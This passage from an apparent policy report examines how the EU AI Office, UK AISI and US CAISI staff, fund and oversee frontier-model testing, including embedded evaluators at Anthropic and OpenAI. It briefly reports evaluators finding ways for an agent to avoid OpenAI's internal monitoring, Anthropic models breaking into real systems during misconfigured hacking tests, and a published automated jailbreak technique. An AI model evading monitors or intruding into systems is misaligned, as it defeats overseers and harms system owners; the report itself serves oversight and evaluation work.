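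Article 4 lets the Commission recruit experts through a public call, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or through a procurement procedure. It can also use a public call to build a standing list, from which it later picks experts without another competition. The list could save a lot of time. Recruiting the panel took nearly a year, and an office that took that long to find testers after an incident would probably test an obsolete model.

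Direct appointment is even faster, but it can give one person two roles. For example, the Commission might appoint a panel member to test a model while she is advising on whether that model is dangerous. If the testing could affect her impartiality as an adviser, the Commission has to give the panel task to someone else.

### Contracts for tests and research

An appointed expert can evaluate a model in weeks, but building a good set of tests takes much longer. The AI Office buys this work through a €9.08 million tender, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

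The Commission's tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- hacking
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, broadly those that depend on how people and institutions use AI

For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and which test results should cause concern. They then build new tests for the Commission, add suitable public ones and write a standard procedure for using them. The office can also order difficult work, such as uplift studies, as needed, and it gets regular briefings on new models and incidents. The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

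SecureBio (2026) reports that it belongs to the consortium that won the CBRN lot, led by FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety group. The other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and compare AI models' scores with those of human experts. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced in *AI safety project work* (2026) that it is working on the part of the tender that covers sociotechnical risks.

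The budget is modest. If the six lots were equal and each lasted three years, each would get about €500,000 a year. In the CBRN lot, six organisations would share that amount. It may be enough to adapt existing tests and write some new ones, but one large uplift study with human participants could use up much of it.

SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI for the same kind of work. Using the same supplier should make American and European results easier to compare, and neither government has to pay for everything from scratch. But if SecureBio's specialists overlook a way to misuse a model, both governments may overlook it.

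The Commission can get some research from its own scientists. Its Joint Research Centre, which runs the scientific panel's secretariat with the AI Office, has published six studies on methods and benchmarks for general-purpose models. The studies could shape how the Commission enforces the rules, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. They aren't binding, but they give developers an early idea of how the office might judge their tests.

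Britain has used contracts to get an outside opinion of AISI itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* is a contract worth about £64,000 for specialists with no stake in AISI's methods to look for faults in them.

AISI runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio has chaired. Under a larger British contract, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025), an outside organisation gets £720,000 to recruit, employ and pay the specialists who write the report. The British government therefore funds these specialists without employing them.

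### Grants

A grant lets researchers look for things an office would not have known to order from a contractor. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought total funding to £27 million.

AISI has also funded smaller projects. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on systemic AI safety, and in April 2025 it named 20 recipients, for a total of at most £4 million. In November 2024 it launched a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds. It also paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work.

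Grants are a poor way to check a model that launches next month, because researchers can't predict when they will discover something. They are better for increasing the number of people who can do such checks in future. A doctoral student with a public grant can learn to test models without taking a developer's money, although this advantage shrinks if developers contribute to the fund.

### The problem of independence

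People who know how to attack a frontier model have usually learned by working for a developer, testing under contract to one, or joining an evaluator that depends on developers for access. Many others would like to work for a developer. An office that excludes all these people will have few testers to choose from, and those few may not be very skilled.

Zenner argues that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry through research grants, testing contracts or policy work. He accepts these ties if the panel as a whole is impartial and enough of its members have none. He worries more about filling the panel with generalists, who in his view produced mixed results on earlier European expert groups.

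The EU's rules are stricter than Zenner's proposal because they apply to each panel member. During their term, members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence". That qualifier avoids ruling out members just for having a chatbot subscription, but it leaves the Commission to decide harder cases, such as a university researcher who gets free computing time from a developer.

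The panel's rules also focus on the individual. Someone who works for a private evaluator may have no personal contract with a developer even though their employer has several. Article 3 of the 2026 regulation handles this better because it requires the Commission to consider shared staff and resources when it appoints a tester.

The rules also leave a gap, because they cover panel members' ties to AI providers but not to the AI Office's suppliers. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel, and FAR.AI leads the consortium that is building CBRN tests for the AI Office. His experience is presumably one reason the Commission wanted him. But if the panel is asked to review those tests, the secretariat, which has a duty to manage such conflicts, should give the task to someone else. The public can check members' declarations of interest online.

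Strict rules on ties to AI companies can exclude experienced testers. If a less experienced one misses a dangerous ability, the result looks the same as if the model didn't have it, and nobody knows that a better tester would have found it. The harm from loose rules is more visible, because a newspaper could report that a company had recently paid the person who cleared its model, and people would then doubt the office's other results too. The EU forbids some current ties, considers past ones case by case and publishes panel members' interests. This compromise seems about right, but it does little about jobs that members may later take with AI companies.

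### One expert under the EU rules

Suppose Inês, a security researcher at a university in Lisbon, is on the Commission's standing list. Company A, an AI developer, paid her to attack its models until 30 June 2026. Her husband sells software for Company B, another developer. The Commission wants to start evaluating Company B's newest model on 1 February 2027.

The 12-month period goes back to 1 February 2026, so it includes five months of her work for A, which count even though A isn't under investigation. Since A competes with B, the worry may be that she will be too harsh on B. The Commission could decide that this doesn't matter much, but her husband's job is a more serious problem. She has to declare his job, and the Commission would be sensible to choose someone else.

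Now suppose the model belongs to Company C, with which she has no connection. The Commission can appoint her, provided she works in a secure environment instead of on her university laptop. C objects because of her contract with A. C is right about the contract, but the Commission already knew about it when it appointed her, and the contract doesn't clearly prove that she lacks independence from C.

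Halfway through the evaluation, C offers her a job starting in September. She has to remain independent throughout her appointment, so she should report the offer, and the Commission may replace her. But if C waits until the day after her appointment ends, nothing in Article 3 stops her from accepting or requires her to tell anyone. A tester who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be lenient from the start.

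The same regulation is stricter with a company's outside advisers. Lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's unredacted files on behalf of a company under investigation must report any job they take with that company or its competitors up to three years after the investigation. Extending this duty to the Commission's own testers would be a modest improvement. Inês could still change jobs, but the Commission would find out if its testers kept leaving for companies they had tested.

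If Inês were also a member of the scientific panel, she would face a longer restriction. For the rest of her two-year term, she would not be allowed to take any new testing contract with A that could affect her independence. A researcher who earns much of her income from such contracts may be unwilling to give them up for occasional paid work.

### Publishing research on dangerous tests

Academic scientists build their careers on publications, but in its tender the AI Office asks for tests that are "private to the Commission". Keeping the tests private makes sense because models may train on published questions, and a detailed biological test could reveal dangerous information to someone who would misuse it. But other scientists can't look for mistakes in a test they can't see, and a young researcher who spends two years on secret work has little to show a hiring committee.

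The scientific panel faces the same conflict. The Commission publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". A cautious official could apply those exceptions to almost any detailed finding about a frontier model.

AISI publishes a lot, including research on attacks. In February 2026 it described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for getting past AI models' strongest defences. Publishing such a technique helps every developer prepare for it, but attackers can read it too. In software security, researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw and allow time for a fix before publishing. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far that approach works for AI safeguards. It works less well for open-weight models, which the developer can't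 repair after release.

Biologists sometimes publish a paper about a risky tool but restrict access to the tool. In October 2026 AISI reported on tests of whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that agents can do this, restricting access offers little protection, and scientists may also have to leave parts of the method out of the paper.

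Offices and scientists can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing before the work starts what the scientists may publish. Such an agreement would suit SecureBio's comparisons of AI models with human experts. The researchers could explain how they chose the experts, how they marked the answers and how well each group did, while keeping the questions secret. A second team with access to the questions could then repeat the study and publish whether it got the same result.

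## How can public offices and private evaluators divide the work?

Independent evaluators already do some of the testing that governments would otherwise have to do. In October 2026 one of them, METR, began working inside Anthropic with about the same access as an employee, which is more than AISI or CAISI has described getting from any developer. A government office could leave the testing to such groups, hire them, or focus on checking their work.

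### What private evaluators do and who pays them

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods.

Evaluators now also check how companies manage their models. METR spent much of 2026 reviewing Anthropic's reports on its own risks, and twice sent someone to try to bypass companies' systems for monitoring their internal AI agents. At OpenAI, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the monitoring and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

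Private evaluators get their money from several sources. METR, a non-profit, reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, several times the value of the EU AI Office's €9 million testing tender. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for its current work there, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. SecureBio has contracts with the AI Office and CAISI, and now does evaluations for Anthropic too.

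Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, shows how close an evaluator and a developer can become. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down and is now one of the external assessors working inside the company.

### Embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI

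Employee-like access covers a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, which invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for embedding evaluators in AI companies. A test of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before its release. Finally, many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors every internal use.

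Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, which get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

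Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company announced four pilots, each with a narrower task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Length | Question | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | How risky are Anthropic's models and practices? | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
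| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Do models try to undermine their developer's control, and would OpenAI notice? | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
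| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | What do a model's internal workings show during training? | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms unusually openly. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators is largely about such models, so the public will learn least about the testing that ordinary external evaluators cannot do.

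Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI that has "scoped rules of access". Apollo's staff can talk to employees OpenAI has approved, but they must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, they can't publish something an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from reports based on office gossip. It also lets the company decide which employees' warnings become usable evidence, although Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

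Critics thought the pilots fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. By the Commission's definition, Anthropic has an embedded evaluation, and OpenAI's pilots are a step toward one.

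### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, but it did not depend on the new access. It was based solely on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers worked under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

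METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. A more capable model could therefore remove the main reason for reassurance even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

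The November assessment used much deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves a company less time to test each model before the next arrives.

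Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports the estimate. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

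The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. That figure is consistent with the public statement, but a reader could easily have taken the statement to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

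Preparing for an outside check can itself uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material to send to METR, an outside evaluator. In that set they found a fourth break-in, from January.

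### Could a government office have found the same?

A public office could have done the October review if it had obtained the internal report. The work required careful readers who understood how tests of a model's behaviour go wrong, and AISI employs such people. The AI Office could probably demand the report, while AISI and CAISI would have to ask for it.

Careful reading can also catch simple errors. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion but thought its evidence was inadequate, and relied partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An office that only read documents would not have had the results of those tests.

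A public office would have found the November assessment harder. The speed of a company's research isn't a property of any one model, so an office would learn almost nothing about it from testing a finished model. The AI Office might be able to request the figures as part of an inquiry into systemic risk, but it would first have to explain why it needed them to judge compliance with the AI Act. METR could examine the evidence because Anthropic had agreed to the question it was investigating.

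One advantage of a government office is that it could brief ministers on the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's public report. Currently, even a full report may not reach anyone in government. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an independent evaluator found something too sensitive to publish and the board disagreed about how serious it was, public officials might not hear of it.

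A government request for the same transcripts might have brought the fourth break-in to light just as easily, because what mattered was that someone outside the company was going to look at them.

### Deciding who counts as an evaluator

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, on top of their own tests, so their choice of evaluator affects whether they comply. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, and when the developer has searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator.

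Someone therefore has to define what makes an evaluator qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, be good at testing, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations commented, and some wanted clearer criteria for independence.

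Public scores would make the second exception harder to abuse, because a developer could not plausibly claim that it could find no evaluator if six groups with high scores were available. Very demanding criteria would have the opposite effect. If only two groups in the world qualified and both were busy, most developers could go without one.

How the office combines the scores matters too. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, while another gets 6 for both. They have the same average, but the first might depend on the developer for most of its income. The office could exclude such an evaluator by requiring a minimum score on each criterion instead of averaging them.

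Developers want evaluators with a track record, but new evaluators have trouble building one because much of the work is confidential. The January workshop will discuss how to take such unpublished work into account, whether embedded evaluators need their own public grades, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should award those grades. Evaluators could show the AI Office confidential reports that they can't show anyone else, but the developer would have to agree to this when it signed the contract.

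Britain is treating the same question as a matter of industrial policy. The government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, came with an £11 million innovation fund. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report the government's estimate that, with the right help, the British industry could grow from somewhat over £1 billion a year now to nearly £20 billion by 2030. Most of that would have little to do with frontier models, because assurance also includes work such as checking a bank's lending software.

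One proposal is for AISI to help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and for the UK Accreditation Service to certify testing firms that meet them. Government departments would get a list of trusted suppliers, and the firms could use the certificate to win private customers. AISI would need a wider mandate and would have to keep the requirements current, because a certificate based on outdated hacking tests would mislead a power company that relied on it.

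Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A public office could adopt parts of such a standard, but it should check for omissions, because evaluators have good reason to ask developers for more access and publication rights but less reason to ask for surprise inspections of themselves.

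### Tools, samples and contracts

Private evaluators' work is easier to check when they use Inspect, AISI's software, because an official can open the log and see which prompts and limits the evaluators used.

The office can then repeat some of the tests. Random sampling works poorly because there are few assessments. METR published about ten in the first eleven months of 2026. If one of ten were badly wrong and an office checked two at random, it would have a 20 per cent chance of picking that one. The office would do better to check every assessment that could affect a release and spend less time on the rest.

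An evaluator's security needs checking as well as its results. All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The tests were misconfigured, so models that had been told they were in a sealed simulation were on the open internet. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

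When an office hires outside evaluators, they may also work for the companies it oversees. SecureBio, for example, works for both the EU's AI Office and Anthropic. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn sits on the EU's scientific panel, which helped with the AI Office's October questions to OpenAI, and a month later Apollo announced its pilot at OpenAI. These ties are not necessarily improper, but an office should know about all of an evaluator's contracts with such companies before assigning it work. It should also reserve tests based on classified information for its own staff and specialists with security clearance.

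### Three models and the experience of financial audit

A government can organise all this in three broad ways.

| | The office tests models itself | The office licenses private testers | The office audits company and private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs most tests | Public staff | Licensed firms | Developers and the evaluators they work with |
| What the office must be good at | Testing | Judging firms and withdrawing licences | Judging evidence, and repeating the tests that matter |
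| Main advantage | Independence, and use of secret information | Can grow with the number of models | Uses the developer's deeper access |
| Likely failure | Too few staff, too late | Firms compete to be lenient | The office checks paperwork and misses a bad test |

Financial auditing shows how the last two work over time. Companies hire private accountants to check their books, and investors rely on the result. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen was properly licensed, but it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

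Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded by a levy on companies with publicly traded shares, to inspect the auditors. The law provided for annual inspections of the largest audit firms. It also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made the partner in charge of an audit hand over to someone else after five years. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of the company's board, rather than the managers whose accounts are being checked, now hires them.

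Inspection has its own weak points. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four biggest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the lists came from a board employee who wanted a job at KPMG. The firm's staff improved the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

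An AI office would be more exposed to this than the accounting board was. It would have only a handful of evaluators to inspect, so they could often guess which of their reports it would look at. Better paperwork would help them less if the office reran the tests itself, since a model's score on a fresh set of hacking tasks doesn't depend on the evaluator's paperwork. An auditing office therefore has a reason to keep some testers of its own.

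A licence to test frontier models would also differ from an auditor's licence because it would certify methods that may soon be out of date, whereas auditors check accounts against fairly settled rules. Licensing makes more sense for routine tests of the many products built on frontier models, because an office could never do that work itself and a standard method might last a few years.

For frontier models, the best default looks like having the office audit the work of companies and private evaluators, and run its own tests where it has secret information or where the result could decide a launch. The office could begin with the company's controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of checks: those on the model, those on the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and those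 on governance, such as who can stop a release. Findings about the model go out of date fastest. The paper cites an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly test would miss about two out of three, while a finding that nobody at the company has the authority to stop a launch could stay true for years.

In December 2025, they also reported little evidence that outside checks covered companies' governance at all. METR's reviews and the embedded pilots have since begun to fill that gap at two companies. Gomez and colleagues propose internal auditors who report to the company's board. These auditors could see more than most outsiders and work continuously, but they would still be employees or contractors of the company, so an office should treat their reports as evidence to check.

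### Money, access and friendships

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Both are stationed inside the companies they examine, but bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them for asking questions it dislikes.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

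METR's published work is evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, that the evaluator is captured. METR twice found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and it considered it plausible that the company had crossed a warning threshold without declaring it. But both times it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and outsiders can't tell whether a less friendly evaluator would have agreed on the same evidence. Either way, Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't make Anthropic act on its criticisms.

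Financial dependence is perhaps the easiest kind to reduce. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially, and Transluce goes further by refusing payment. But donations can stop, and some donors may have their own ties to AI companies. A levy on developers, like the one that funds the accounting board, would be steadier. The public office could collect it and assign the evaluators, so developers would pay for tests without choosing the tester. Developers would object that the office might send people they don't trust with their secrets. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest suggests a compromise, in which a company could reject an individual for a stated reason but not choose the organisation.

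Access is harder to arrange. A law could guarantee it, but evaluators would then lose some of the informal help that companies give to evaluators they invite. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic has approached Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Outsiders can't repeat an assessment that rests on six people's reading of internal documents, but a public office could send a second team with the same access, at least when the first team's conclusion is surprising.

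Rotation and cooling-off periods can reduce conflicts of interest that arise from friendships and careers. Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an evaluator and a company it assesses. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, and the AI Office plans to discuss rotation and cooling-off in January. In a field this small, long bans could make it hard to recruit evaluators, because a researcher who may not work for any frontier company for three years after an assessment might never agree to do one. A ban of six months or a year, followed by public disclosure, would probably deter the most obvious exchanges of favorable assessments for jobs without driving away too many evaluators.

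An office could also ask for two things that would burden developers very little. One is the unredacted version of each embedded evaluator's report, held under the same confidentiality rules as the developer's other secrets. The other is notice from developers whenever they refuse an evaluator's request or end its access early, along with the reason. Anthropic or OpenAI could still dismiss an evaluator, but the government would know and could ask to see what the evaluator had been examining.

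## What staff, money, computing and security does an office need?

An office needs staff who can judge whether an evaluator's tests were good, because otherwise the evaluator's confidential report is of little use to it. Such people are scarce. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, the EU AI Office has about 40 people in the unit that deals with the most powerful models, and CAISI's budget would pay for roughly 40 people if it spent money on nothing else.

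### Staff and budgets in 2026

The AI Office's total headcount is a poor guide to its ability to test. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), the EU's technology commissioner told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit. On either count, well over half the office's staff do other work, such as promoting AI in European industry.

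The office as a whole was also no bigger than the Commission had planned two years earlier. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) gives the same number for the planned staff. The office has since started to grow. McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

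AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, without dating either figure. Some of these staff research alignment or the resilience of society, so the number who test models is smaller.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the 2026 figure is closer to $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, but CAISI also has to buy computing and hire contractors.

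| Office | Staff closest to frontier testing | Budget | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 to just over 40, mid-2026 | €46.5 million at the start, for the whole office | 38 more people to monitor AI companies, announced 31 July 2026 |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff, undated | £66 million a year, undated | "Long-term resourcing commitments" |
| CAISI | About 40 at most, estimated from its budget | $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with the loan | White House request for $28 million in fiscal 2027 |

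*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports a $28 million request for CAISI and puts the office's current base at $11 million. The request would expand CAISI while cutting NIST's laboratory funding by about $115 million. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that NIST had already lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office. Its information technology laboratory had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left.

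Congress hasn't settled on a figure either. In June the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than the White House asked for, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called it "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need.

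### Estimates of how many people an office needs

Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph's summary, it did so because the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph adds that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer than the office's own staff, which makes the problem hard to solve by hiring.

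Pour Demain's figure of 160 people covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, not the whole AI Office, which Forkast puts at roughly 165 people after its summer expansion. The office had about 40 people in its safety unit for that supervision. If all 38 new recruits joined them, the EU would be about halfway to 160.

That is unlikely, because the office has been taking on other work, and staff assigned to it aren't available to test frontier models. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes plans for 53 more staff to centralise enforcement of the AI Act and manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under supervision. Christoph explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, proposed making the office the only supervisor of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model,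 and of AI built into very large online platforms, such as a shopping site's chatbot.

Stein and colleagues suggested in a 2024 paper on public and private auditors that large jurisdictions might need hundreds of auditing staff. AISI is closest to that number, although Britain is the smallest of the three jurisdictions. The EU's safety unit and the whole of CAISI would each need to be several times larger to reach it.

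Based on the tasks that the White House has given CAISI, IFP estimates that a limited version that runs basic evaluations would cost $26 million a year, and one that can do all of them would cost $84 million. IFP adds 10 per cent to staff costs for other overheads, then 18 per cent of the new total for contracts and computing. Working backwards, $26 million would pay for about 57 people and $84 million for about 185.

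So three estimates point to an office of between 150 and a few hundred people. Their agreement is limited evidence, because IFP used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks and all three come from people who want governments to do more. IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what the US needs, because testing a model takes no longer in a country with a bigger budget.

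### A calculation for one year of testing

An office's workload depends on how often developers release new models. If six developers each had a major release every 110 days, the pace cited in Gomez and colleagues' paper on internal auditing, they would produce about 20 a year. Suppose an office tests each model in four risk areas, such as hacking, biology, safeguards and loss of control, and each area takes three people three weeks.

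20 releases × 4 areas × 3 people × 3 weeks = 720 person-weeks

A full-time employee works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, training and illness, so the office needs about 16 testers (720 ÷ 44). If developers halved the interval between releases, it would need 33.

Sixteen people are enough only if releases are evenly spaced and any tester can do any job. Companies often release models at about the same time as their rivals, and a virologist can't fill in for a network security specialist. If three models arrive in the same three weeks, the office needs 36 people at once. It can hire for the peak, test fewer areas or let some models wait. An office with a 30-day testing period can't let them wait long.

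The calculation also assumes that the tests already exist. IFP budgets $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. If staff numbers follow the same ratio, 16 testers need about 29 colleagues to develop the tests. IFP also allows one manager or support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which adds five to eight people.

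| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Running tests on 20 releases a year | 16 |
| Building tests and writing standards | 29 |
| Management, operations and other support | 5 to 8 |
| Total | 50 to 53 |

That is already more than the EU's safety unit had in July, and close to IFP's limited version of CAISI. It leaves out long-term research, the engineers who maintain the testing platform, a security team, and the lawyers that an office with legal powers needs for every formal request. It also leaves out the staff who would read company reports and repeat private evaluators' tests.

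IFP expects the work of building tests to shrink because, it argues, a good test can run "for many years" before it needs a major update. AISI's results on hacking tasks suggest otherwise. In about a year, the best models went from failing all its short expert-level tasks to succeeding on most attempts. Offices will probably have to keep paying to build tests, at least in the areas where models are improving fastest.

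### Computing

Running a hacking test through a company's own servers is cheap. An attempt at a short task, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost AISI about $10 on average. Five attempts at each of its 70 comparison tasks would therefore cost $3,500, and ten full attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated company network, would add $850 at Claude Opus 4.6 prices. Testing twenty models this way would cost under $90,000, about a quarter of what IFP allows for one technical employee.

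Computing gets expensive when the office has to run the model itself. An open-weight model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so an office using chips with 80 gigabytes of memory needs at least 13 of them to load one copy. Running many tests at once takes several copies. Training the model further, to see whether someone could remove its safeguards or bring out a hidden ability, takes still more computing power.

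The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best arrangement for computing of the three offices. It reports "priority access" to British public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. AISI shares these programmes with other users, but priority matters more to a testing office than ownership, because it needs a lot of computing for a few weeks at short notice. IFP's formula would give a fully equipped CAISI less than $6 million a year for computing. The EU AI Office buys cloud support through its testing tender.

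### Recruiting people whom companies also want

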